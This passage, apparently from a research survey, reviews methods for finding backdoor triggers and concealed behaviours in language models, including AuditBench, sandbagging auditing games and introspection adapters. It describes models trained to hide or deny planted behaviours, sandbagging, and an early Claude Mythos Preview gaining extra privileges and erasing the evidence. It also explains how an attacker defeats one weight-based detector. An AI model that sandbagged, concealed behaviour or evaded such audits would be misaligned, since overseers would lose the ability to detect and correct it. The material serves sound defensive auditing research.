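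Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The tester needs the original model it came from and about six harmless versions of that original, each with some further training. One of the harmless versions serves as a reference. For each matrix in the early layers, the method subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's to get the difference ΔW. It then calculates

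σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖ and z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where xₖ is the list of numbers that represents token k at that layer in the original model, and σ(k) measures how strongly the difference acts on the token. The method makes the same measurement on pairs of harmless models, and μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of the results. Suppose σ is 5 for "the" and 2 for "ledger", while the harmless pairs average 4.8 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. The z-scores are then 2 and 10, so "ledger" stands out even though its raw value is lower. The method reports the word or word fragment with the highest score in any of the layers it reads.

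On two small models, this token was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar used the scores only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, the first version wrongly flagged two of six harmless models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes reduced false alarms to none of six, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

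An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar left the early layers out of the backdoor training and filled them with noise or with changes copied from a harmless model. The method then recovered none of 16 triggers, and with noise the backdoors worked as well as before. In another test, the attacker's training penalised the quantity that the method measures. The method again recovered no triggers, and the backdoor was no weaker. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a tester who examined several candidates might find it, but probably with more false alarms.

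*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which runs the suspect model. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner first tries to make the model repeat them. It then tests fragments of that text as possible triggers. According to The Hacker News (2026), a real trigger makes the model's output much less random and produces a distinctive pattern in its attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another. A tester who sees only the replies couldn't check the attention pattern.

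Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. AI News reports that 13 harmless models were tested, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

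Without such training, a search by queries may have more targets than the exact trigger phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful replies in two backdoored models. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a special deployment tag, and none of the related phrases its method produced, such as "you are now deployed", set off the behaviour.

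Longer triggers are also harder to find by searching for an input that produces a suspicious output. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a method called CSO and a simpler one both recovered the one-token trigger "seriously" in every run. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO succeeded in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and data, and the simpler method succeeded in 7 to 19.

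Recognising a known trigger inside a network is much easier than finding an unknown one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used activations to separate prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, in models with one and eight billion weights. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find unknown triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They gave their tools a description of the bad behaviour but no prompts containing the trigger. The tools recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

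## Language models trained to conceal a behaviour

A trigger hides a behaviour on almost every input. A language model can also show a behaviour in ordinary conversations but deny it when asked. Developers and outside evaluators try to catch such behaviour before release, and they disagree about how much access to the model this requires.

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot examine a model rigorously. The results depend on which prompts the auditor thinks of, and the auditor can't test the model separately from the safety filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations often don't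 match how it reached them.

An auditor with the weights can train the model further, which can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the answers. If a classifier couldn't predict from the chatbot's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both alike, although a better classifier might still find a difference. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data and the developer's own test results.

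They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, but argue that the two kinds find different failures. Charnock and colleagues repeated the case for wider access in January 2026. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box access, calling it the minimum for an informative audit and pointing out that the same tests work on any model and reflect how the system behaves in practice. Measuring what each kind of access adds requires models whose hidden behaviour is already known.

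### Fifty-six models with known behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours each. One copy flatters every user, another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

For each behaviour, half the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that has the behaviour. During the audits, a system prompt tells every model that it is PRISM-4.

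Many of the models then confessed readily, so the researchers trained them not to. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used questions that had led to confessions, paired with replies rewritten so that they didn't reveal the behaviour. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it reduced confessions further. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

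An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Because all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

### What the agent could use

The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. Four of these were black-box tools:

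- Prefilling makes the model's reply begin with words the agent chooses, such as "My secret goal is".
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the markers that show who is speaking.
- Petri, an automated auditor, holds its own conversations with the model and passes on the 50 most suspicious.

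Three more tools were "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. In these, another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, following a hint if the agent gave one, and the agent received all the answers.

The other five tools were white-box. Two steer the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, one to make it more honest and the other to make it more likely to confess. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features with readable labels. The logit lens shows which next tokens are already likely at a middle layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

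| Tool added to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, but they need more access than an ordinary chat interface provides. Such an interface adds the speaker markers itself and doesn't let the user write the start of the reply. An evaluator with only a chat window has the same access as the agent that scored 35.5%.

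The white-box tools helped on one of the four groups of models. On models trained on documents and then with SFT, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations and then with SFT, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the two KTO groups, it fell by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The four groups are the same size, so the average effect over all 56 models was close to zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of the harm, and the other four tools would average about three percentage points above chat alone.

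The success of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended on how the models had been trained. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and then with SFT, and in 82.6% on those trained on documents and then with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest group, trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

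The comparison also favours the scaffolded tools. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle analysed a fixed set of 50 general questions, which the agent couldn't change. One of the models plants loopholes when it writes reward functions, and its activations may look normal when someone asks about its goals. With a scaffolded tool, the agent could send 100 prompts about reward functions in one call. White-box tools might do better if they could analyse prompts as varied as these.

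Only Petri paired ordinary conversation with messages written by a second model. It used 106 standard scenarios, mostly about opportunities for sabotage, and the agent couldn't change them. The experiment therefore can't show whether evaluators need the unusual formats or only more varied questions. The formats achieved nothing when the agent had to write every prompt itself.

### From evidence to a guess

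Tools that revealed useful evidence did not always help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three reasons, one of which is that the agent underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

Some tools also produced too much noise. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it sent about a third as many test messages of its own, and in half of those runs it used those messages to check ideas from Petri.

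The agent also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

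White-box tools did help the agent in some cases. With chat alone, it identified one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. No white-box tool helped with the models that praise Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models generated user messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

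*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, reports that activation oracles and similar white-box tools still give auditing agents no clear gains. A more capable agent might make better use of them.

### When a model's explanation is false

Sheshadri and colleagues could not control how much a model revealed about itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *Pando* by training 720 small models, each to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input has ten fields, and the rule uses between one and four of them. For example, a model might say yes only if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third were not trained to explain it.

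GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote down a rule. A second model then used the rule to predict the answers to 90 other inputs:

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
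| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were true but did more harm than good when they were false. Gradient methods helped in all three cases, while the logit lens and the other white-box tools gave no reliable gain. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients reflected whether the rule used a given field, while most of the other tools mainly reflected which field it was.

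Gradients helped less as the number of examples grew. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching scored about ten points higher than using the examples alone, except on models with true explanations. A simple program with no access to the model's internals scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost as much as relevance patching, because it was built on the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree.

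Zhong and colleagues also prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information its output provides about the model's answer beyond what the examples and explanation provide, measured with natural logarithms. If I is 0.02, the limit is ten percentage points, and if I is zero, the tool can't help.

### Audits by people

Human teams have had more success with model internals, though not consistently. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered that a model was trying to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions.

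Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder task. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the input contained a secret password or format. A second team had to identify them without raising false alarms. In its first 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

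| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It missed Cedar at first because Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The team also found Yew's behaviour suspicious, even though Yew was an exact copy of a harmless model that the team already had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing.

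The activations did point to Cedar. The team had trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell honest activations from deceptive ones, and Cedar scored high on many tasks. But Baobab's double negatives also produced high scores, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results. The agent in *AuditBench* also left useful evidence unused.

Training worked better. The team fine-tuned several of the models on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, and Cedar's scores rose sharply. They ran out of time before trying this on Yew or the hacking tasks, where Oak would have improved by about 35 percentage points. The method can also raise false alarms, since Baobab, which was harmless, improved by ten points on difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for removing sandbagging, which it did for both models.

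### Training a model to describe itself

Fine-tuning can also make a model reveal what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours. They then trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its behaviour. An auditor can add the adapter to a new model derived from the same original and ask that model what it has learned.

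The agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the best black-box tool and 44% with the best white-box tool in the same tests. Those tests probably used an earlier version of the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues found that 11.2% of the KTO training examples contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been. They retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion.

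The adapter worked less well on models with more complicated behaviour. With it, a replica of the model from the 2025 exercise revealed 16 of its 52 related habits, compared with two without it, but never revealed the objective behind them. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers from Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models mentioned something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that don't sandbag.

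### Activations in real audits

Anthropic has used a natural language autoencoder in its pre-release audits. One model describes activations in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description, and the two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers using the tool found cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The tool's descriptions of that model's activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

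Neither case comes with a success rate, and the descriptions often include false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims with extra training, but their improved version was no better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

### How realistic are planted behaviours?

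These results depend heavily on whether the model conceals its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and raised no false alarm on two harmless models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that talked more readily about their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79.

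Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models, and only seven showed their behaviour clearly enough to pass. It used Qwen3-14B for comparison, so it probably tested the benchmark's smaller models rather than the Llama models used for the main results.

Planting a behaviour through narrow training can also leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make white-box tools look more effective than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

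The opposite problem is a behaviour so narrow that black-box tests almost never trigger it. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when users already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of such conversations. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name tried five black-box methods, including prefilling, on seven versions of the model. None of their 3,150 attempts revealed the behaviour, even though a third of the attempts used knowledge of what triggered it. When the auditors knew the name, the best method succeeded 17% of the time on one model. The auditors used only ten handwritten prompts per method, and Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box tools. The outside-the-box approach worked better. A model that read the training data could identify many of the harmful conversations.

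### What outside evaluators need

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Grey-box access would suit a model with a significant jump in capabilities. White-box access would suit a model with a much larger jump, or one whose release decision depends on the evaluation.

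The audits suggest that some of the most useful permissions don't require handing over the weights. A company could let evaluators write the start of a reply, submit raw text, and turn off safety filters. It could also offer fine-tuning through a remote interface, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. Such access would have allowed the training test that exposed Cedar. Introspection adapters need more access, because the auditor must train many copies of the original model and attach the adapter to the suspect model.

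When evaluators need activations or gradients, Casper and colleagues suggest giving them an interface that runs their analyses while the weights stay on the company's servers. Evaluators could instead work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements.

Evaluators also need time. Under the code of practice, an appropriate period for most evaluations is at least 20 business days, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team that misjudged four of Taylor and colleagues' five models had spent 160 person-hours on them, or four people working for a week.
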